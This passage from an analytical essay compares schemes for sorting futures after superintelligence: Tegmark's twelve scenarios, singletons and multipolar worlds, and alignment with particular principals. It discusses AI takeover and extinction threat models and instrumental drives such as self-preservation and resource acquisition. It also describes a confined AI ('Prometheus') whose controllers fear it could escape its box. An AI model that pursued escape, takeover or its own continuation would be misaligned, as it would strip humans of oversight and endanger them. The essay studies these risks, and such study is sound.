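# Sorting post-superintelligence futures by whose values prevail

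## Two ways to sort the futures after superintelligence

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers have imagined very different futures after one arrives. In some, a machine keeps the peace and everyone lives in comfort. In others, a small group rules permanently, AIs trade among themselves while people live off their investments, or nobody survives. An aftermath scheme is a list or grid that sorts these futures into types. The physicist Max Tegmark published an influential one with twelve scenarios, and researchers, think tanks and bloggers have published many more.

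One reason to sort possible futures is to consider more than two outcomes. The online essay *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, which arranges the possibilities as a tree, starts from the common view that either humanity aligns its AI and lives happily or everyone dies. Its author once held that view, and now compares it to playing chess without realising that a draw is possible. Sorting futures also has a more practical use. *The future of AI*, in which the Centre for Future Generations presents five scenarios to policymakers, recommends testing a policy against a range of futures to find solutions that hold up across them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, built five scenarios partly by morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties, giving each a few possible values and examining the combinations.

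The order of the questions matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses a tree of eleven yes-or-no questions, which would allow 2,048 combinations if every question applied everywhere. The tree has only twelve endgames because the later questions appear only on some branches. The first question sorts every future, but a later one may never come up for half of them. In this tree, the question about alignment comes before the one about whether a handful of companies control the technology. Five of the twelve endgames involve an AI takeover, and they differ in whether people benefit, live under tyranny, die or suffer. The sorting doesn't depend on whether one AI took over or fifty did.

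*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) has the opposite gap. It distinguishes four possible outcomes. In the first, one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In the second, politics or the interaction of the machines prevents any single superintelligence from doing so. In the third, many autonomous machines come to depend on one another in an ecosystem that nobody can stop. In the fourth, machine ability never reaches the human level. Six constraints determine which outcome follows, including limits on self-improvement, on energy efficiency and on how fast machines can renew physical infrastructure. The six do not include whose aims the machines pursue.

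A scheme's primary axis is the distinction that forms its main groups, and every other difference becomes a subdivision or drops out. Takahashi's primary axis is, roughly, the number of powers and their relation to one another. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* also begins there, separating futures in which one agent controls everything from those with a stable balance of several. Other writers begin with who is in charge and how that turns out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Stages of Survival* lists five outcomes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and none is defined by the number of powers. The world may permanently lack AGI, people may keep control of it and either avoid or cause a catastrophe, or AGIs may take control, with or without a catastrophe.

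### One power or several

A world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. By Bostrom's definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

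Under this definition, a singleton can be human or artificial, and Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and a human mind that moves into a computer, becomes superintelligent and dominates the world. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of people with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be nearly undetectable in daily life.

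All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of these problems include arms races, a rush into space that burns up resources everyone could have shared, and evolutionary pressures that lead to bleak ways of life. But a singleton has no rivals or neighbours, so nothing outside it can correct a bad one. When one state among many ruins its economy, rivals may overtake it, some of its people leave, and neighbours supply a better example. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and he suggests that surveillance and mind-control technology might make one permanent.

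In two of Bostrom's cases, the number of powers depends on what the parties want, which makes it hard to keep the counting of powers separate from the question of values. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals, he would count them together as one agency, and so as a singleton, although none of them rules the others. He says the same of a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, provided that the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

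A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can overrule all the others. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as a world that no single agent takes over, and adds that predicting it requires knowing how the agents interact, which predicting a singleton does not. The number of powers can vary enormously. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who calls singleton and multipolar futures AI monotheism and AI polytheism, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few competing AIs from a "fully diluted" world with almost infinitely many. Game theory can model the oligopoly, but for the fully diluted world Millidge turns to the tools of economics and evolution.

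Polarity is the number of independent powers at the top of the world order, one or several. Some authors count only superintelligences. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future shaped by one superintelligence unipolar and a future shaped by many multipolar. If a thousand superintelligences bound themselves to a single enforceable constitution, they would form a singleton by Bostrom's definition but a multipolar outcome by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. Counting all powers is more useful for comparing aftermath schemes because it also covers futures in which the top power is a government or a person with obedient machines.

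### Aligned with whom

Futures with the same number of powers can differ in what those powers want. Where the powers are AIs, or depend on AIs, the relevant concept is alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motive, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. For example, it might buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. A misaligned AI is not trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical case as one in which the AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

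The operator in this definition could be anyone. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply these terms to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*. In one of their examples, Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark does not change course. His model is aligned with him but not with society at large, so asking whether a model is aligned is incomplete without specifying with whom.

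*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) generalises this, arguing that calling a system aligned involves judging for whom it is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment. The system's formal objective may not capture the real goal. The principal may be unable to see or check what the system is doing. There may also be many principals who want different things. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others, so a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still serve one group at the expense of the rest.

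LaCroix's notion is wider than Christiano's, because it implies that a principal who cannot monitor the system has an alignment problem even if the objective is exactly right. Christiano's notion is easier to sort futures with, because it depends only on what the AI is trying to do and for whom. But alignment in this narrower sense does not guarantee a good future, since an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the system is misaligned, it may disempower everyone. If it is aligned, the few people who control it may gain unparalleled power, which they could use to seize control covertly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders.

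To sort futures by values, we need to know whether the AI serves any human principal and, if so, which one. Together, the answers largely identify the prevailing values, which are the aims that actually determine how the world's resources are used, whoever holds them.

### The grid of four cells

Combining polarity with alignment gives four kinds of future. In the grid below, "aligned" means the most powerful AIs serve some human principal, and "misaligned" means they serve none. Each cell gives one of many possible examples.

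| | One power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with a human principal | One AI guarantees security and a few common rules on behalf of humanity as a whole | Many AIs trade and compete under human law, each on behalf of its owner |
| Misaligned with every human principal | One AI kills everyone and makes paperclips | Many AIs with different goals compete for resources and mostly ignore people |

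The first picture is Bostrom's unobtrusive machine, with humanity specified as its principal. If the principal were a single general instead, life under the machine could be completely different, but the future would stay in the same cell.

The picture of trading AIs follows Millidge, who describes many agents trading peacefully under existing human governments, laws and property rights. Such a world could tolerate some alignment failures. Millidge compares rogue AIs to criminals in a generally cooperative society, and expects the aligned majority to contain them as long as attack is not much easier than defence.

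Both misaligned futures come from *60+ Possible Futures*, a long list of short scenarios. In one, an AGI quickly improves itself, kills the humans and converts their atoms into paperclips. In the other, people build many AGIs with different goals, and the AGIs fight over resources and sometimes cooperate. They largely ignore humanity because humans are not among their greatest competitors.

The table's right-hand column oversimplifies, because a population of AIs can have mixed values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine one in which a tenth of the AIs share humanity's values, which fits neither row. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* uses a grid with more columns. It combines Aristotle's distinction between rule by one, by few and by many with whether the rulers seek the common good.

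One way to sort the four futures in the table is by how many powers there are. This groups the AI that protects humanity with the AI that exterminates it, and the trading AIs with the ones that ignore people, so whether anyone is alive to enjoy the future becomes a distinction within each group. Another way is by whether the AIs serve a human principal. This groups the protector with the trading AIs, and the exterminator with the AIs that ignore people. The distinction within each group is then whether people live under one authority that nobody can challenge or among rivals that can check one another.

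The choice of scheme can also change the number of futures. If quality of life in a multipolar world depends heavily on where a person lives, *Ranking the endgames of AI development* allows that several endgames are happening at once. Takahashi's scheme would treat the same world as a single multipolar scenario.

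## How Tegmark sorts his twelve scenarios

Tegmark (2017) set out his twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0*, a book about AI for general readers. He is a professor of physics at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. The scenarios fill chapter 5, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", each under its own heading. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes Tegmark as exploring the pros and cons of each scenario without arguing that any of them will happen. He thinks it is a mistake to ask passively what will happen, and wants people to ask what future they want, according to extracts from the book on sive.rs.

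The chapter's summary, which Innovation Vista reproduces in a review, sorts the scenarios into three groups, roughly by whether humans survive. Someone choosing among futures will probably want to know that first. Superintelligence coexists with humans in five scenarios, something prevents superintelligence in four, and humanity goes extinct in three.

### Coexistence, prevention and extinction

Four of the coexistence scenarios involve AI that is willing to live alongside people. In libertarian utopia, humans share the world with cyborgs (part human, part machine), uploads (human minds running on computers) and several superintelligences, and property rights keep the peace. Land becomes very valuable compared with manufactured goods, so landowners can lease a small part of their land to the machines and live comfortably on the income permanently. People without property have no such income,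 and a clever enough machine could trick owners into signing theirs away.

In the benevolent dictator scenario, one AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people living under it approve. The AI has divided Earth into sectors to suit different tastes, including sectors for learning, art, pleasure, religion, wildlife and traditional farming. It bans harming other people everywhere, and each sector adds local rules, so people whose values clash can live apart under the same ruler. Those who break the rules go to a prison sector for retraining, unless they receive an instant death penalty. Disease, poverty and crime have disappeared, but SuperSummary notes a drawback, which is that people no longer play an active role in shaping their future.

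The AI in the protector god scenario also wants people to be happy, but it works in secret. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), the Future of Life Institute's cheat sheet to the twelve, describes an AI that knows and can do essentially everything but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control. It hides so well that many humans doubt it exists. In the zookeeper scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

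People can also force coexistence on a superintelligence, as in the "enslaved god" scenario, where they confine it and make it work for them. It produces technology and wealth beyond anything people can now imagine, though less than a free AI could. It might also break out. Tegmark believes some AI researchers aim for this scenario by default.

In the prevention branch, each scenario has a different obstacle to superintelligence. In gatekeeper, people create a superintelligence to prevent a second one and otherwise interfere as little as possible. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, but technological progress stops for good at the limit the AI enforces. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has advocated a more active version, a "Nanny AI" that would also slow technology down to keep people from destroying themselves. In 1984, named after George Orwell's novel, a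 human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. In reversion, people go back to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In egalitarian utopia, nobody has much incentive to build a superintelligence. Humans, cyborgs and uploads have abolished property, and everyone has a guaranteed income and free access to software.

In the extinction branch, conquerors is the scenario most people associate with AI disaster. AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method humans don't understand. It need not hate them. Tegmark compares humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric project. In descendants, AIs replace humanity gently. A global one-child policy shrinks the population over generations, and the AIs treat the remaining humans so well that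 they feel they belong to the luckiest generation ever. These people come to see the AIs as parents see a child who surpasses them. In self-destruction, humanity kills itself before superintelligence arrives, for example through nuclear war or engineered disease.

### What readers preferred

The Future of Life Institute ran an online survey alongside the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents. Respondents were asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, what sort of future they wanted, who should be in control if superintelligence arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. SuperSummary reports that egalitarian utopia was the favourite in a poll Tegmark conducted, presumably this one.

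Anyone could take the survey, and the page that presented it also promoted the book. The respondents were therefore people interested enough in the subject to find the survey and fill it in, and the large sample does not correct for that.

The favourite is also hard to interpret because each scenario combines several features. Egalitarian utopia has a guaranteed income, no private property and no superintelligence. A respondent might choose it for the income and see the lack of superintelligence as a drawback, or the other way round. The separate questions about wanting superintelligence and about who should control it are easier to interpret because each covers only one issue. According to SuperSummary, egalitarian utopia is also inherently unstable because somebody may build a superintelligence anyway.

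### The properties behind the branches

The book also compares the scenarios by properties including whether superintelligence exists and whether humans exist, are in control and are safe. The table below lists these four properties for each of the twelve scenarios. Its entries are inferred from the descriptions above, not copied from the book.

| Scenario | Superintelligence exists? | Humans exist? | Humans in control? | Humans safe? |
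|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No, they share the world | Only while property rights hold |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if they obey the rules |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | Less than they believe | Mostly |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | No | Yes, in captivity |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Yes, some of them | Depends on the controllers |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes, except over superintelligence | Not from one another |
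| 1984 | No | Yes | Yes, some of them | Depends on the state |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Yes | Without modern technology to protect them |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Yes | While it lasts |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – |
| Descendants | Yes | No, in the end | – | – |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – |

The first two columns almost determine which of the three branches a scenario belongs to. It belongs to coexistence if humans and superintelligence both exist, to prevention if humans exist without superintelligence, and to extinction if humans don't exist, whether or not superintelligence does.

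The one exception is the gatekeeper scenario, which has both humans and a superintelligence but sits in the prevention branch. Tegmark's placement makes sense if the branch is about stopping progress towards further superintelligence, since the gatekeeper was built only to do that. But "prevented" then includes one world in which a superintelligence holds ultimate power. The extinction branch also groups different outcomes. Superintelligence outlasts humanity in the conquerors and descendants scenarios, while nothing replaces humanity in self-destruction.

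The answers in the other two columns don't follow the branches. Within coexistence, the answer on human control ranges from a plain no in benevolent dictator to a qualified yes in enslaved god. Because the question is about humanity as a whole, the answer is the same whether everyone has a say or a few hundred people give the orders. In 1984, for example, humans are in control even though most of them live under surveillance.

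Two scenarios can match on all four properties and still differ in something Tegmark cares about. Conquerors and descendants have the same entries in the first two columns, and the other columns don't apply because no humans remain. Tegmark holds that a cosmos full of AIs without subjective experience would be a meaningless waste of space, however impressive its architecture. By that standard, the value of either future depends greatly on whether the AIs that replace humanity are conscious, which neither scenario's definition specifies.

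Globaia's later *How It Could Go* uses two such properties as its main structure, plotting 26 scenarios by how much control humans retain and the wellbeing that results. Eight routes to an AI takeover form a separate layer. The plot makes it easy to see that a scenario can be high in control and low in wellbeing, or the reverse, which sorting scenarios into three branches can't show. Globaia observes that most of its scenarios involve surrendering control. But its control axis, like Tegmark's question, treats humanity as a single group.

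### Counting the powers

Neither the branches nor these four properties include polarity. Sorting the twelve by the number of powers produces quite different groups.

| Number of powers | Scenarios | Branches they come from |
|---|---|---|
| One, an AI | Benevolent dictator, protector god, gatekeeper, zookeeper | Coexistence and prevention |
| One, a human state | 1984 | Prevention |
| Several | Libertarian utopia | Coexistence |
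| Left open | Enslaved god, conquerors, descendants, egalitarian utopia, reversion | All three |
| None survives | Self-destruction | Extinction |

The four scenarios under a single AI are the clearest cases of a singleton. The benevolent dictator bans the creation of a rival superintelligence, and the gatekeeper exists only to prevent one. Conn calls the zookeeper omnipotent and the protector god essentially so, which leaves no room for an equal. Gatekeeper is the least obvious of the four, since many human governments could continue under the AI, each with its own taxes and borders. It still qualifies because none of them could overrule the AI on building a rival superintelligence, and a singleton doesn't have to control most of daily life.

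The 1984 scenario counts as having one power because of an argument about giving up technology. If only some countries renounce a transformative technology, the others gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. Tegmark concludes, in a passage included on sive.rs, that only a global totalitarian state could sustain broad renunciation. The surveillance state in 1984 would therefore have to cover the world, or at least every part of it able to build a superintelligence.

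The same argument applies to reversion. An Amish-style world has to keep every group from picking up modern technology again, because any group that did would soon dominate its neighbours. Either some authority enforces the old ways everywhere, in which case there is one power after all, or the arrangement probably won't last. Egalitarian utopia has a similar problem, though it relies on a lack of incentives rather than a ban. Conn's descriptions of these two worlds specify how people live but not who, if anyone, governs them.

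The remaining cases are open for other reasons. In enslaved god, power belongs to the people who confine the single AI, and they could be a company, one government among several or a world body. A rival group might also have its own captive AI. Conquerors could involve one AI or many. Conn writes only that AI takes control, while SuperSummary refers to a race of conquering AIs. Descendants has more than one AI, although a planet-wide one-child policy suggests that they act together.

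Libertarian utopia is the only scenario with a strong case for having several powers, but whether it does depends on who enforces property rights against superintelligent owners. If a single agency did this and nobody could resist it, the world would have one power, with an active market under its rule. If the superintelligences enforced the rights by keeping one another in check, the world would have several powers.

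Sorting by polarity puts a paradise, a zoo and a police state in one group of five, and it leaves another five scenarios without a definite place. But ignoring polarity also loses information. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reuses Tegmark's scenarios in a table of possible consequences for humanity and puts libertarian and egalitarian utopia in the same row as peaceful coexistence, with or without private property and a basic income. That row combines a world with several superintelligences, where people have to worry about what those superintelligences want, with a world that has none, where people only have to worry that someone will build one.

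### Multipolar outcomes in chapter 4

Tegmark discusses worlds with many powers at more length in the chapter before his twelve scenarios. That chapter, Chapter 4, covers the intelligence explosion and includes a section called "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff makes it easier for someone to take over the world, while a slow one makes an outcome with many competing players more likely.

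The book's opening story illustrates the fast case. The Omega Team, a secret group within a company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at programming other AI systems. The team launches it on a Friday morning, when it is still slightly worse than they are at this task, and by nightfall they are using its tenth version. Prometheus first earns money from small online jobs, doubling the team's funds every eight hours until it earns about a million dollars a day and starts to run out of jobs. The team then launches a media company with films that Prometheus makes, and within three months that company takes in more than $100 million a day. Competitors have no time to respond, partly because they don't know that Prometheus exists. In a slow takeoff, they would have had time to build their own systems.

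In chapter 4, Tegmark also uses the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody would gain by changing strategy alone, to analyse the number of powers. A large group can protect its cooperation by giving some power to a higher level that punishes cheats, as citizens do when they accept a government. The hierarchy is stable only if the levels also have reason to tolerate each other, because citizens who get too little in return may overthrow the government. Over history, coordination has extended across ever larger distances. Tegmark describes the present world as stuck in a multipolar equilibrium, with competing nations and multinational corporations at the top, and thinks technology has advanced far enough that a world with one power would probably also be stable.

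Tegmark thus treats polarity mainly as a result of the transition, which may explain why he could leave it out of so many of the scenarios. We can compare descendants with conquerors as worlds to aim for without knowing how many AIs are involved. The number is harder to ignore when working out how to reach or avoid one of those worlds, because the speed of takeoff and the chance of a takeover both affect it.

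### Where alignment comes in

A common reading is that the book sorts futures by the AI's goals. Shortform's guide to *Life 3.0* presents a superintelligence's goal as the primary factor in how it will change the world, then covers three optimistic scenarios and three pessimistic ones. This is reasonable as an account of causes, because the benevolent dictator and the conquerors may have similar abilities and differ mostly because of their goals.

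Chapter 5 doesn't form its main groups by whether the AI is aligned. Four of the twelve scenarios contain no superintelligence that could be aligned or misaligned. The extinction branch combines AIs that exterminate people, AIs that gradually replace them and a war that people start themselves. The prevention branch puts the gatekeeper, an AI that faithfully pursues the goal its makers gave it, next to three worlds without superintelligence. If the chapter sorted by alignment first, the gatekeeper would probably be grouped with the protector god, and the zookeeper would be closer to the conquerors.

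Alignment first appears one level down, inside the coexistence branch. The chapter's summary separates superintelligence that coexists because it has to, as in the enslaved god scenario, from "friendly AI" that wants to. This distinction is about motive, so it comes close to alignment in the narrow sense of trying to do what someone wants. The sorting is still rough, because the friendly group includes the zookeeper along with the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the AIs of libertarian utopia. A review of the book in Reading the Markets (2017) also counts the zookeeper as peaceful coexistence.

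Elsewhere in the book, Tegmark defines friendly AI as superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours, and the zookeeper doesn't easily fit that definition. Its humans lament their fate. The AI wants some of them to exist and feeds them, so its goals overlap with theirs on survival but apparently on little else. In the summary, "friendly" seems to mean only that the AI chooses not to get rid of people. This is much weaker than sharing their goals, but it is enough for a scheme that sorts scenarios mainly by whether humans and superintelligence both still exist.

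The question of whose goals the AI serves comes up later still, most clearly in the enslaved god scenario. Conn writes that the AI's technology and wealth can do good or harm "depending on the human controllers". *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* more bluntly describes people living in their own heaven or hell while the machine carries out the wishes of human elites. The scenario therefore covers outcomes as far apart as the best and worst of the other eleven, even if the AI itself stays the same.

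The Omega Team's story shows in detail how this could work. The team isn't sure how Prometheus's goals will develop as it improves itself, so they confine it. The main system has no internet connection, and the programs it writes run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For each audio transcription job, one sound file can go in and one text document can come out, and then the team wipes the box's memory. They give up the lucrative market in computer games because a game needs full access to the player's hardware, which might let Prometheus escape, but they still get rich from its other work. Confinement limits what Prometheus can produce, but it lets the team get useful work from an AI whose motives they can't vouch for.

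An enslaved god need not be aligned with its controllers in the narrow sense, since it may work for them only because it can't escape. While the confinement holds, the controllers' values prevail. If it fails, the AI's values prevail and the world moves to another scenario, possibly benevolent dictator or conquerors. The story's chief executive chose the Omegas partly for their idealism and their commitment to helping humanity, and the Omegas believe that someone less idealistic will build such a machine if they don't. If that less idealistic group built the same AI first and confined it in the same way, every entry for enslaved god in the table of properties could stay the same.

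The AI's own interests may also matter in this scenario. Tegmark notes that people who defend keeping machines as slaves tend to argue that machines lack a soul or consciousness, which is also how people have defended enslaving beings they considered inferior. If the confined AI is conscious, it is a victim even in the version where its controllers are kind.

The question of whose aims prevail can also arise without a superintelligence. In the 1984 scenario, the rulers decide how everyone else lives, and their world could be harsh or merely stifling depending on what they want. Sorting scenarios by whether the AI is aligned leaves out 1984, egalitarian utopia, reversion and self-destruction. They can instead be sorted by whose aims decide how the world's resources are used, which works for every scenario that leaves any human or machine to have aims.

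## Whether the AI is aligned

Writers who sort futures first by whether the AI serves any human principal usually expect the futures where it does to contain most of what people care about, and the rest to contain almost none of it. They argue that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that most goals give an AI a reason to gather resources, and that a goal that leaves out part of what people value may produce a world with almost nothing of value in it.

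### Why the gap should be large

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

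Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal, so an AI could be highly intelligent without seeing that counting sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could plan superbly without the faculty needed to understand them fully.

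The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. If designers learn to set an AI's goals reliably, we can predict its goals from theirs. An AI copied in detail from a human brain might keep human motives. But Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

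The second step, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, gives a reason to doubt that an AI with a pointless goal would pursue it quietly and do no harm. The thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very different agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources.

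Resources matter most for the fate of everyone else. With advanced technology, an AI could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it wanted. It could also build self-replicating spacecraft, so that one successful launch would eventually bring it a large part of the observable universe. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to do this, because it could use the extra material to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly, as long as doing so didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Humans could get in the way of such projects, and their bodies and cities contain useful matter. An AI that cooperated with humans only because this served its goal would stop when it no longer did.

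Bostrom makes this argument most confidently about a singleton. An AI with rivals might find that others have already claimed everything within reach. He also warns that strategy among several superintelligences could change the analysis in ways nobody yet understands.

The argument so far implies that a misaligned AI may use up everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the earliest writers to warn about misaligned superintelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it almost certainly wouldn't make anything good in the process. He asks readers to imagine a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A second mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery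 or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, leaving nobody to enjoy them.

Each of these minds lacks only one component of human values. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would do this much damage, though not that every one would. He also doesn't expect evolution or reflection to restore the missing component. Most possible agents would explore just enough to find a good option and then exploit it indefinitely, because they would have no desire for novelty for its own sake.

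*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives a more general version, in which slightly different value systems lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation. This effect depends on the optimisation being extreme. A person who never got bored might live an odd life, but everyone else would go on doing other things. If that person controlled all the world's resources, nobody else's preferences would make up for what was missing. Carlsmith's definition applies to humans as well as machines, so two people's values could diverge in the same way if either of them had that much power.

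### Aaronson and Barak's five worlds

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak use this gap as the final branch of their scheme. They modelled their worlds on five hypothetical ones that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, which differ in how hard certain computing problems are.

In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints people, much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool, and it does a lot of good overall. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite grows rich while many people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on subordinates who could refuse an order. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without human help, resemble an alien civilisation and treat people as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse,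 AIs are just as independent but are hostile or indifferent to humans, who go extinct.

The authors also drew a tree that branches on whether civilisation will recognisably continue. If it does, and AI hasn't fizzled, the outcome is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, the outcome is either Singularia or Paperclipalypse, and the descriptions of these two worlds differ mainly in how the AIs treat people. None of the branches depends on the number of AIs.

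This last branch is close to the alignment question but not the same. Aaronson and Barak say the AIs of Singularia might be kind by careful design or merely because of their human origins. AIs that were kind only because of their origins might not be trying to do what any person wanted, so they could be good for people without being aligned with anyone in Christiano's sense.

Whether the AI is aligned affects which policies make sense. To steer towards Futurama and away from AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak recommend competition law and open science to spread AI development more widely. One commenter, Jisk, objected that these would be close to the worst possible policies if Paperclipalypse were the real danger, because they would encourage a race between developers. Aaronson agreed that the two worries can justify opposite rules and gave this as a reason to regulate slowly and cautiously.

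Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) collects predictions on a public forecasting site. On 18 October 2025, its 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves about a quarter for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI remains a tool and the outcome depends on how people use it, thus received more than half of the probability. The site will settle the question in 2050. If Paperclipalypse had happened by then, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so forecasters who care about their scores have little reason to predict it.

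### Whether a misaligned AI needs a single strange goal

Aaronson and Barak's description of Paperclipalypse mentions AIs with a strong but oddly specific goal, such as maximising paperclips. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the disaster doesn't require such a goal, because a thousand uncontrolled desires would have the same result for people as one. He described an AI whose training leaves it with thousands of small desires. About 90% are easy to satisfy, but the rest call for using up all the nearby galaxies, and the world that best satisfies the whole collection contains neither happy humans nor any other interesting civilisation.

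Barak replied that they had presented the single goal only as the standard picture, and that a thousand strong goals are basically the same as one. He questioned whether the goals would be strong, meaning that they would require using up galaxies, and couldn't think of any human goal like that. Most people, he wrote, would recoil from even a noble goal that used all of Earth's resources. People have also learned to preserve species, partly because they can't predict what they will need. Barak expects the future to remain uncertain even for a superintelligence, which would then have the same reason to preserve things, including humans.

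Jisk defended Yudkowsky's picture by arguing that it requires only a few strong goals among many weak ones, and that chance could easily produce those few. Barak didn't think the proportion mattered much. He added that an AI whose goals might change would have another reason not to destroy things, since it might want them later.

Yudkowsky seems right that the number of goals matters little, and Barak's case doesn't depend on it. They still disagree about how much a typical AI would want. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips counts against Barak, because that AI gathers unlimited resources to pursue a very modest goal. But the example assumes that expansion has no relevant downside, and an AI as uncertain as Barak expects might see a downside in destroying things it could need.

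Even if Barak is right about conservation, it would protect less than it first appears. Another commenter, Paul, suggested that an AI could keep the option of intelligent biological life by maintaining small zoos or DNA banks. This would give the AI more control than leaving people free, since they might build a competing AI. A future in which an AI keeps some humans in case they are useful is closer to Tegmark's zookeeper scenario than to Singularia.

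Aaronson and a commenter called lewikee also disagreed about how likely bad goals are. Lewikee claimed that, without a lot of alignment work, self-improving AIs would overwhelmingly lead to Paperclipalypse. Aaronson thought this came from imagining a superintelligence as a more or less random draw from all possible minds. He drew a comparison with Boolean functions, which turn strings of zeros and ones into a yes or no. A random Boolean function has many properties that almost none of the useful ones share, and the AIs that people build may be just as atypical of possible minds.

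Lewikee answered that the problem was self-improvement, not random selection. An AI might start out with goals close to ours and drift, like a car pointed west with its steering wheel tied in place and a brick on the accelerator. Aaronson replied that a car doesn't know it is about to hit a tree, whereas an AI would start with the whole intellectual output of humanity. In his experience, more capable language models are easier to align in some respects because they understand what people ask of them, although their failures may also do more harm. He said he kept switching between this optimistic view and Yudkowsky's.

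Aaronson's evidence about understanding is weaker than it looks because, under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could know exactly what people want and not care. But training on human writing could shape what an AI wants as well as what it knows. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, so it can't settle how often training will succeed.

### Soares's estimates

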